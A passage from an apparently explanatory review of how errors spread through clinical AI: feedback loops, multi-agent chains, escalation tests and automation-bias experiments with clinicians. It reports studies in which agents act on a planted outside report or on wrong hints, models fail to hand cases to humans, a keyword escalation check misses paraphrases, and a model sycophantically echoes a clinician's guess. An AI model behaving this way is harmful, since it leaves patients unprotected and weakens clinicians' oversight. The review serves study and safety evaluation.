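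A hand-over can also create new errors, which the formula leaves out. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) evaluates a language model that rearranges existing reports into templates. Trainee doctors found content that the original did not support in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). In the 50 X-ray and 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity scores, the most common problem was missing text. If such a step removed the key finding from 1 in 100 correct reports, each hospital in the worked example would gain about 10 errors a month, more than the 8 that get past its radiologists.

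### One fault in fifty hospitals

The total for the fifty hospitals is an average, and it would be the same if each hospital used different software with an equal average miss rate. The actual total would vary less around that average, though, because a good version at one hospital would tend to offset a bad one at another. When all fifty use one product, a bad version affects them all at once.

*Insurability of Correlated Ontological Failure* (2026) puts this problem in an insurer's terms. If losses at n sites are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per site shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If every pair of sites has a correlation of ρ, it cannot fall below √ρ times the standard deviation of a single site, however many sites there are. The standard formula for the multiplier is

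√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For fifty sites, this comes to 14% with no correlation and 51% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.25. Adding a thousand more sites would barely change the second figure. The paper is mainly about deliberate attacks on clinical AI, and it presents the correlation between sites as a prediction to be tested later. The arithmetic also applies to an accidental fault, but nobody can use it to price or plan for one without an estimate of ρ.

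### Loops between administrative tools

An event tree follows events in one direction, but in a clinic the consequences of an error can feed back to the first step. If a triage tool wrongly sends a patient to a routine clinic, the patient may return with worse symptoms and need another appointment, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, simulates a loop of this general kind. It models five AI tools used in primary care for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referral management. Assessors usually evaluate such tools one at a time and put them in a lower risk class than diagnostic tools. The simulation ran 100 times on 1,000 patients from Synthea, a program that generates artificial medical records. Its inputs include three figures based on published evidence: a 28%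 error rate for triage, a 2% inflation in a measure of doctors' billable work, and an 8-percentage-point shift towards higher billing levels for visits.

The preprint introduces a "cascade amplification factor" to describe the outcome. The factor is 1.0 when errors simply add up, above 1.0 when the total grows faster than that, and below 1.0 when the errors partly cancel out.

| Simulated set-up | Factor | Interval |
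|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| All five tools, no loop | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| All five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

The threshold for clinical relevance was set at 1.2 before the runs, and only the version with the loop exceeded it. With the full pipeline, about 61% of the simulated harm concerned patients' care, mainly through missed interventions. The preprint recommends governing the loop rather than the individual tool.

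A calculation simpler than the simulation gives a rough idea of how much of this result comes from the assumptions. Suppose a share g of the error in each round returns to the start and causes the same amount of new error. The total is then 1 + g + g² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − g). Getting from 1.009 to 2.245 takes a g of about 0.55, and a g of only 0.16 is enough to pass the threshold. Any steady loop that returns errors in this way will push the factor above 1, so the finding that a loop amplifies errors follows almost directly from including one. The size of the effect depends on how much error returns and how many times it goes round, and the three published figures above do not measure either. In *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a follow-up on deliberate tampering with the same five tools, the only scenario to pass 1.2 had 100 feedback cycles.

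The narrow intervals in the table cover only the random variation between simulation runs with the same inputs, not the possibility that the inputs are wrong. The factor also does not measure how serious the errors are, so a factor of 2 applied to a trivial error may matter less than a factor of 1 applied to a serious one.

The simulation still gives a reason to look for loops, which also appear as feedback arrows in STPA control diagrams. A practice could test the simulated loop against its own records by counting how many patients come back after a wrong referral and measuring how long the extra visits delay others.

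### When a model learns from its own mistakes

A slower feedback loop runs through training data. Developers update a model on recent patients' records, some of which already contain the effects of the old version.

Suppose each hospital using the chest X-ray software sees 20 tumours behind the heart a month. As in the earlier table, the software misses 8 and the radiologist catches 1.2 of those, so 6.8 enter the archive reported as "clear". These are at most 0.8% of all abnormal films, which a developer might well accept, but they are 34% of the tumours behind the heart. If the developer uses the radiologists' reports as the correct answers for training, the next version learns to treat about a third of these tumours as normal.

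Testing on the same archive would hide the problem. The software finds 12 of the 20 tumours, or 60%, but the reports record only 13.2 tumours, so the measured rate would be 12 out of 13.2, or 91%. The developer can avoid this by taking the correct answers from another source, such as a later CT scan or a cancer registry, though this causes a delay.

A model's prediction about a patient can also change what happens to them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a predicted prognosis can become self-fulfilling by influencing treatment. For example, a team might treat a patient less actively because the software gives a poor chance of survival. If the patient dies, the death then counts as evidence for the prediction.

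The loop can also start with correct alerts. Suppose a sepsis alert works well and nurses treat the flagged patients early, so few of them deteriorate. In the next set of training data, the warning signs seem to lead to good outcomes, and a model trained on that data may stop giving the alert. *Clinical deployment environments* makes the general point that when a model changes clinicians' behaviour, the historical patterns behind its success become obsolete. A hospital that sees the alert's accuracy fall therefore cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model has failed or helped.

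Adam and colleagues (2020) and Vaid and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of feedback in simulations. Simulation suits the question because the researcher knows the true outcome and can run the same patients with and without the model, which no hospital can do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such feedback an under-recognised threat to the validity of these prognostic models.

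The speed of the loop depends on how often a model changes. A locked model stays the same until its developer releases a new version, which gives someone a chance to check it. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* warns that medical models that keep learning while in use could pick up dangerous associations after approval. Its example is a model, not in clinical use, that classified asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk. The model had learned a real but misleading pattern in its training data, presumably that hospitals had treated such patients more intensively. An adaptive system could learn a pattern like this between inspections. It may also overwrite something it had learned correctly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

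### Chains of language models

Developers have begun to link language models so that one model's output becomes another's input. They call each model an agent and give it a role, often with tools for looking things up or taking actions. One agent might read the X-ray report, a second might check it against the patient's history, and a third might book the follow-up. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging agents, sorts them into three levels of autonomy. At the first level, the agent makes suggestions. At the second, it breaks the work into parts and uses tools while a clinician reviews the results. At the third, it runs the whole workflow and turns to people only for exceptions. Zhu, Tian and colleagues found no system that fully reaches the third level, and they list cascade failures among the open risks.

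*Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) suggests that a later agent can act as a barrier by repairing some of an earlier agent's errors. The paper tested a two-agent system by planting a clinical error early in each case and scoring the final advice on eight aspects of quality. The full chain, in which the second agent worked on the first agent's diagnosis, scored 4.07 points higher than a general-purpose model working alone and 2.23 points higher than the first agent alone. This gain cannot be used as a catch rate in an event tree, because the eight aspects include completeness and transparency as well as error detection, and the developers were testing their own product.

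The opposite can happen too, as Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. They used five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to act out consultations based on 214 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The agents played a patient, a doctor and a specialist, supplied test results, and gave the doctor hints. Without hints, the doctor agent's final diagnosis was right in 58% of cases. The team then inserted hints at the turns where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had shifted most.

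In one experiment with 25 cases, the doctor agent got 60% (15 cases) right without hints. A wrong hint during the patient interview reduced this to 32% (8 cases). A wrong hint during the discussion with the specialist reduced it to 40% (10 cases), or to 48% if the hint came with reasons. Correct hints at both stages raised it to 76%. Liu and colleagues describe the specialist stage as more fragile, but their figures show a larger drop at the patient stage. With so few cases, the difference between 8 and 10 correct diagnoses is too small to show which stage is more fragile. In another comparison, a wrong hint lowered accuracy only from 50% to 48%. Repetition seemed to lower accuracy further, from 44% with one wrong hint to 36% with three.

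The correct hints also had a drawback, because they made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Wrong hints led it to order more tests and disagree with the specialist more often. A hospital could monitor extra tests and disagreements as signs of trouble, but only if its system saves the conversation between agents.

Adding more agents to check each other will help less if they share the same weaknesses. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes teams in which an agent assigned a specialist role gave only generic medical knowledge, so the panel of experts in effect repeated one opinion. Some teams also left contradictory claims about the same clinical fact unresolved. Gains over a single model varied across sets of medical questions. The calculation for the two radiologists applies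 even more strongly here, because agents that run on the same model probably find the same cases hard. A clinician may therefore mistake agreement among five such agents for five independent confirmations.

An error can also enter a chain from outside. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) includes a test case in which a department's own CT report describes a new 24-mm mass in the adrenal gland and recommends further investigation. The researchers planted a second report, from another hospital, that describes the mass as "most likely adenoma", usually a benign growth. If the agent believes the outside report and cancels the investigation, it has acted on a transmitted error. Other test cases include a GP who still has the old version of a corrected report, and a recommendation filed under another patient with the same name. The researchers traced when an agent opened the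 outside report, which later action broke a safety rule, and which actions a check had blocked, most of which a test of the final answer alone would miss.

### How the connections change the spread

In a simple chain, each agent receives messages from one other, but many systems have a coordinator or let every agent read every message. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of false statements among agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. The model separately represents how readily an agent adopts an error and who receives messages from whom. In both the experiments and the simulations, errors quickly saturated groups with many connections or a central hub, but accumulated more slowly when communication was decentralised.

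An agent is more likely to adopt a false statement when several others repeat it. If each repetition has a 30% chance of persuading the agent, messages from four agents raise the chance to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, assuming the messages act independently. A hub that sends messages to every agent adds to the danger because its errors reach all of them. For the same reason, it may also be the place where a check takes the least effort.

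The shape of the network is not enough to predict the outcome. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to misleading information and combines these responses along the path the work takes. In its model, the prediction also depends on where the error enters and which agent's output becomes the final answer. An error in the first agent of a chain can affect everything after it, while the same error in a side branch may never reach the result. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Xinwen Liu (2026) found a statistical association between how agents are connected and the type of failure. This association could help engineers diagnose a failure, but it does not show that the connections caused the failure.

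An error that travels further is harder to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and reports a median of 5 recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one set of runs, invented facts came to light after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5. The 8.5 figure rests on only ten cases, but if it holds up, it is concerning for diagnostic work, where the central risk is misreading a real image or result.

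These four studies of connections and distance suggest what a hospital should record about a chain of agents, such as what each agent passed on and which agent received it. None of the studies is about medicine, so their rates of spread should not go into a clinical event tree.

### Whether a system hands over to a human

The last barrier in many designs is a rule that the system should stop and call a person when something is wrong. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested whether models do this. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and turned them into 400 episodes by changing the wording and the information provided. In each episode, a model had to choose between answering, asking for clarification, declining, and handing the case to a human, which they call "escalation". For example, a request for a repeat prescription might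 be routine in one version, lack the dose in another, and be followed in a third by a message about symptoms of an overactive thyroid.

The five models did well when the information was complete and consistent, and the best chose an acceptable action in 97% of those episodes. But even with instructions to look for risks, they missed between 32% and 97% of the handovers that the benchmark required. When they should have handed over, one model usually asked a question and another nearly always just answered. A model used as a barrier in an event tree would therefore have a catch rate between 3% and 68%, which doesn't account for what the human does after the handover.

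Two of the smaller models did worst on contradictions. They chose acceptably in 91% and 94% of episodes with an outdated summary, but in 0% and 12% of episodes where two sources conflicted or a patient played down worrying findings. A normal X-ray report for a patient who keeps coughing is one such conflict, and in the missed-cancer example it was one of the last chances to catch the error.

The models' own confidence was little help, because it averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly changed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues then added a simple program that searched the text for signs of contradiction, missing information and danger. This cut missed handovers to 12–24%, but it also handed over 7–17% of the cases that did not require it. The program depended on exact wording. In a separate test it recognised all of its trigger phrases but none of the paraphrases. It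 also raised a false alarm over "pharmacy, lot number", because the phrase contains "arm" followed by "numb".

A system may detect a problem and still fail to correct it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) ran 60 cases based on consumer-finance complaints through three stages, all using the model GLM-5.2. The first made a decision, the second audited it, and the third was meant to handle difficult cases. When Rahman removed, compressed or muddled the evidence, every audit in a valid format reported the damage, but the last stage recovered none of the cases. The share of outputs in a valid format tended to rise, so software that checks only whether a form is complete would have passed many of the failures. The ratings of detection and recovery came from the models' own outputs, so people need to confirm them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports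 a similar pattern in Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of agents. In 41% of its failed runs, the system detected a problem but did not respond effectively, and in 90% of them, evidence that contradicted the error was available but unused.

A later stage that receives only damaged evidence may be unable to recover the correct information from it. The useful response would be to fetch the original evidence or call someone who can. A hospital can test whether this happens by following each alarm to see who acted on it.

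### Older models and synthetic cases

The failure rates in these experiments are specific to the models tested, and models change quickly. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the smallest model missed 97% of the handovers and the largest, which was also a newer one, missed 32%. All five were small by current standards, and four ran on a single laptop chip. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for every role. It dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A hospital that installs a chain of newer models cannot assume that the failure rates will be the same or that the failures have gone. Better models may reject more false statements, but they may also write false statements that the next agent is more likely to accept. The effects of shared information and of where an error enters seem more likely to last, since they depend less on how capable each agent is.

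Synthetic cases limit the results in another way. When researchers plant an error in every case, they learn what happens to an error in a chain but not how often one would arise, so these studies give no value for p in the event tree. The cases are also tidier than real ones. An exam question has one correct diagnosis and includes the facts needed to reach it. Zheng and colleagues decided the right action for each episode without having clinicians review the answers, and they say the test does not establish clinical outcomes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the "human" who gave hints was another copy of GPT-4.1 with access to the correct diagnosis. Real clinicians would give worse hints in some cases, but they would also sometimes notice things that no agent had mentioned.

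*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures how false content grows along a chain of agents, using a score that combines fixed rules and a language model's judgement. The judging model's errors may not be independent of the agents' errors. If it makes the same mistake they do, the score will understate the growth.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testers should look beyond single components, and research is only partly moving that way. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agent systems by their main concern. For 105 it was behaviour, and for only 14 it was whether a system stays valid over time. Yet time before discovery had the widest range of any input in the worked example, and only real faults in real hospitals can show how long it is. Simulated agents also can't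 supply the radiologist's catch rate, which has to be measured in people who read films after seeing the software's marks, including wrong ones.

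## Experiments with clinicians: how often staff pass on a wrong output

Experimenters can measure the radiologist's catch rate for the event tree without waiting for real errors to be discovered, because they choose the errors themselves. They give clinicians cases with known answers, attach correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, and measure how far accuracy falls when the advice is wrong.

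### How the experiments work

In many of these experiments, each clinician judges the same cases twice, once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they have time to forget the first reading. In others, researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the AI's advice.

These experiments can measure both automation bias and the catch rate for the event tree. Suppose radiologists working alone find 70% of the tumours that the software overlooks, but only 40% once they have seen its "clear" mark. The drop of 30 percentage points is a measure of automation bias. The catch rate is 40%, because the event tree has to count every missed tumour, including those the radiologists would have missed without the software.

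A percentage can also understate the risk if it includes cases where the advice was correct. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an experiment in which clinicians gave up a correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases. If the 6% refers to all cases, and the advice was wrong in 30% of them, clinicians gave up a correct decision in a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong.

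Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A radiologist makes a commission error by reporting a nodule only because the software outlined one, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the software outlined nothing.

Most research on clinicians and AI tests whether the tool helps on average. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and classed the results of 121 as positive, though they warn that many took place in controlled settings and few looked at patient outcomes. A tool can help on average even if clinicians do much worse on the cases it gets wrong, as long as those cases are few. Some researchers leave them out altogether. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep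 throat screening*, for instance, tested only correct advice.

### Wrong ratings and false flags

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, ran the experiment that later researchers most often cite. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but in fact chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

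| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers reflects more than automation bias. Every image came with a suggestion, so the left-hand column includes any help from correct suggestions. Readers who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating also count as wrong. Even so, the right-hand column is close to what is needed for an event tree, and it implies that the best readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

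Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied a larger group of 457 clinicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased, meaning consistently wrong in the same way. This drop is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and comparisons differ too much to say why.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how a false flag leads to more tests. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 magnetic resonance (MR) scans, with and without a commercial AI tool, in sessions at least four weeks apart. The tool had flagged at least one harmless feature, such as a looping vessel, on 10 of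 the scans. The researchers did not tell the radiologists how the scans had been chosen.

For each false flag, the table shows how often readers rated an aneurysm there "certainly not present" and how often they recommended another scan. Each group of three readers made 30 judgements.

| Readers | Certainly not present, without AI | With AI | Further scan, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
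| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |

Only the changes among inexperienced readers were statistically significant. Nearly all the extra scans they asked for were MR scans. They did not recommend the more invasive test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a tube, more often than before.

The same inexperienced readers also gained most from the tool, finding all of the real aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Taking the tool away from junior staff would prevent the needless scans, but those staff would miss more aneurysms.

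Aneurysms are rare, so false flags can outnumber true ones even if the tool is fairly accurate. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm, that the AI detects 91.2% of them, and that it clears 83.5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 162. Kim and colleagues say that one flag in nine would be correct, but their inputs give one in ten. If inexperienced readers reacted to those 162 wrong flags as they did in the experiment, about 65 more healthy people would have a further scan. This estimate is rough because it comes from three readers and ten selected scans.

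### When the software overlooks something

Kim and colleagues did not test false negatives, but they saw reason to worry about them. Many readers in the study assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The median share that they also missed therefore rose from 29% to 61%.

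In the earlier worked example, the software missed 20 abnormal chest X-rays a month at each hospital. A radiologist who caught 71% of them would miss about 6, and one who caught 39% would miss about 12. The study tested only ten readers on deliberately difficult mammograms, so it cannot establish the catch rate for chest X-rays. But the result suggests that a hospital should not use a radiologist's unaided performance as that rate.

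Misses are also rare, which further weakens the feedback described in the hazard analysis. In the aneurysm example, the AI does not flag 820 of the 1,000 people, and only about 2 of those 820 have an aneurysm, so a reader who trusts the lack of a flag will almost always be right.

### When experience protects

Experience helped in both experiments with false advice on images. False flags did not significantly change how the most experienced aneurysm readers rated the scans, but the most experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

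The difference may be due to how easily readers can check the AI's output. A false aneurysm flag marks a particular spot, and a neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of looping vessels can recognise another. A BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole image, which may contain nothing that clearly refutes a suggestion one step too high or too low. This explanation would also fit the professional breast-screening readers, who missed more cancers with the AI despite their experience, since a missing prompt gives the reader nothing to examine. None of the researchers tested the explanation by varying how easy the advice was to check.

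Qualifications are a poor proxy for skill. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the radiographers were newly qualified and may perform much like final-year students. All participants viewed the images one at a time on their own devices, which may have held back those used to better screens.

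Inaccurate advice can also mislead physicians when they believe it came from a person. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians inaccurate advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. The advice lowered their accuracy under both labels, according to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. A hospital that replaces the AI with a second doctor may therefore still lack independent checks if the first doctor sees the second's opinion.

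### Physicians and language models

Language models give advice of another form. Instead of an outline on an image, a physician gets a diagnosis with fluent reasons.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six vignettes (short written cases) and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the vignettes. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from the errors, and whether it helped at all is unknown because the trial included no untrained physicians.

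Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult vignettes and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

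Together, the trials suggest that physicians have trouble telling when a language model is right. Sánchez suggests this is because a doctor can check a flagged spot on a scan at a glance, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, telling doctors to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not help much, because they would then accept more of its errors or reject more of its correct advice.

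Pooling the trials does not yet give a usable number. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met its criteria, but only two reported comparable figures for diagnostic accuracy. Pooling those two, it estimated that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the model improved or reduced accuracy.

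Two other studies used combined scores for diagnosis and management, which improved by 4.88 points with the model. But Wang and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They found no overall time saving. Documentation quality improved, but rates of factual error remained at about 26–36%, which is a concern for anyone who later relies on the notes.

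Newer models than GPT-4 probably give wrong advice less often, but clinicians will not necessarily catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Outside the test room

Experimenters plant many more errors than a clinician would normally meet. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, half of the aneurysm scans had a false flag, and one group of physicians got flawed advice in half of its vignettes. These proportions are not estimates of how often real tools err. They may also affect the catch rate, though it is hard to say in which direction. A reader who keeps noticing errors may grow wary, so the experiments could understate how readily people follow a tool that is nearly always right. They could also overstate it, because the researchers had deliberately built up trust, with ten correct suggestions in the mammography experiment and five correct examples in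 the aneurysm one, and because no real patient was at risk.

Machines that record a heart trace are a rough comparison from an older technology, as they have long printed a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians caught most of those errors, unlike the radiologists with the mammograms.

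Workload is another difference. Kim and colleagues think their readers examined the scans more thoroughly than usual because they had been told to look for aneurysms. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* draws on earlier research to argue that heavy workloads, complex tasks and limited time make automation bias more likely. That seems plausible, but direct tests with current AI tools would be more convincing.

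The aneurysm tool cut average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds per scan. Very experienced readers saved about the same percentage of time as the whole group, and false flags did not significantly change their ratings, so faster reading is not necessarily careless. The risk is that managers respond by booking more scans, leaving no time for the occasional case that needs a second look.

Frequent alerts can produce the opposite error, called alert fatigue, in which staff ignore a correct warning. If nine out of ten flags are false, dismissing one quickly is usually the right decision, but staff then dismiss the correct one out of habit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite Ancker and colleagues (2017), who found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the same ones were repeated, and Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that doctors responded less to an AI's prompts as a series of colonoscopies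 went on. Filtering alerts does not always remove the work. In another study, a triage step spared physicians but passed the task to someone else.

Automation bias and alert fatigue can affect the same person using the same tool. A radiologist could tire of the software's false flags and start to dismiss them, yet still assume that an unflagged film is normal. A hospital that monitors only how often staff overrule the AI would see many rejected flags and might wrongly conclude that its radiologists are judging the films independently.

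Vignettes also end when the participant gives an answer. In practice, a colleague might question the report the next morning, or a GP might investigate a persistent cough. But the next doctor might instead repeat the error with more confidence because a radiologist has signed the report. Vignettes therefore can't show how many patients an 11-point drop in accuracy would harm.

### Reading before seeing the AI

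One remedy is to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the AI's output. They then have their own judgement to defend, and any disagreement with the AI is visible.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a strict version outside medicine. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. When the advice was wrong, 74.4% of first answers were correct, and participants kept 83.9% of those, so the share of correct answers fell from about 74% to 62%. When the advice was correct, 10.6% of first answers were wrong, and participants changed 59.2% of those, which raised the share of correct answers from about 89% to 96%.

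These figures make it possible to work out when such advice is worth giving. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the advice is correct, L the loss when it is wrong, and w the share of cases in which it is wrong. The net effect is

(1 − w) × G − w × L

which is zero when w = G ÷ (G + L). Here G is 6.3 points and L is 12.0 points, so the advice would improve accuracy overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about a third of cases. Most clinical tools would pass that test easily. The formula treats all errors as equal, however, and a hospital would give a missed cancer far more weight than a needless CT.

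Participants followed the AI less often under this arrangement than under others, but their overall performance was not significantly different. They evidently rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

Medical evidence on the order of reading is mixed for a similar reason. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and a language model assessed each case separately and the model then compared the two opinions in writing. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with their usual resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and clinicians in neither order did better than the AI alone, which scored 90%.

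*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found more benefit when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. Averages like these improve when clinicians follow a good tool, but they do not show what happens in the few cases the tool gets wrong, where reading the case before seeing the output ought to help.

Clinicians can also influence a language model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's tentative diagnosis can steer the model to the same wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the diagnosis. The paper suggests safeguards, including asking a neutral first question and recording both opinions before either party sees the other's, but presents them as ideas to test rather than proven remedies. If the chest X-ray software were a language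 model and a radiologist typed "probably infection?" before asking for its opinion, its answer would not be an independent check.

### Explanations and withheld advice

Many developers hope that clinicians will be able to spot an AI tool's errors if the tool explains its outputs. For images, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the AI's output.

Jabbour and colleagues found that image-based explanations gave clinicians no significant protection against wrong AI advice. Even with ordinary advice, explanations can add little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically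 significant.

Other studies have had better results with explanations or displays of uncertainty. The review by Strong and colleagues included 53 studies of these features, and 38 reported that they helped people understand the AI or improved their accuracy. But 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. The counts overlap because some studies found both.

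A heat map shows which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output, not whether the output was correct. If the AI mistakes two crossing shadows for a nodule, the map would highlight the crossing, and a radiologist might take that as confirmation. If the AI misses a tumour, the map may highlight nothing of interest. An explanation is more likely to help if it gives the clinician something to check independently, such as an earlier scan or the patient's blood result.

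A more drastic remedy is to withhold the advice that is most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that pooled the language-model trials, proposed suppressing selected AI recommendations, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin list this strategy as a way to reduce automation bias. Under the formula for face matching, a tool can be useful overall and still do harm in a group of cases where w is high, such as blurred films or unfamiliar equipment. Hiding its advice in those cases removes L but also loses G.

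The developer has to recognise those cases in advance, which is hardest when nobody knows about the fault. If software misses tumours behind the heart and reports high confidence each time, a rule that withholds uncertain outputs will not catch those misses. The screen must also make clear when an output has been withheld. The earlier hazard analysis found that a radiologist might take a missing mark to mean "clear", and the breast-screening experiment suggests how much that could matter.

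### Whether routine use erodes skill

Every remedy so far assumes that the clinician can still do the task unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether that ability declines at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

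The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez treats the result as an early warning, but there are substantial objections. The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, so differences between the patients, the season or some other trend may have contributed to the result. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasts. Even a real decline could come from habit or from how the clinics organised their work. A doctor who is used to prompts might search less actively on a day without them, but recover within a week if the AI were withdrawn.

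Doctors also detect more adenomas while the AI is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it, mostly because they found more small ones. A patient whose doctor has the AI running may well be better off even if the doctor has become somewhat worse without it.

Errors are most worrying when the tool stops working or overlooks a growth. In both cases, the patient depends on what the doctor notices unprompted. Budzyń and colleagues measured only colonoscopies without AI, so they cannot say whether doctors also became worse at finding what the AI misses while it is running. A hospital could find out by having staff read some cases without AI at regular intervals, starting before it installs the software so that it has a baseline.

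### Conditions for meaningful oversight

Rules on medical AI often rely on a "human in the loop", meaning a clinician who reviews each output. Law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight depends too much on this clinician, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), calling the arrangement more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

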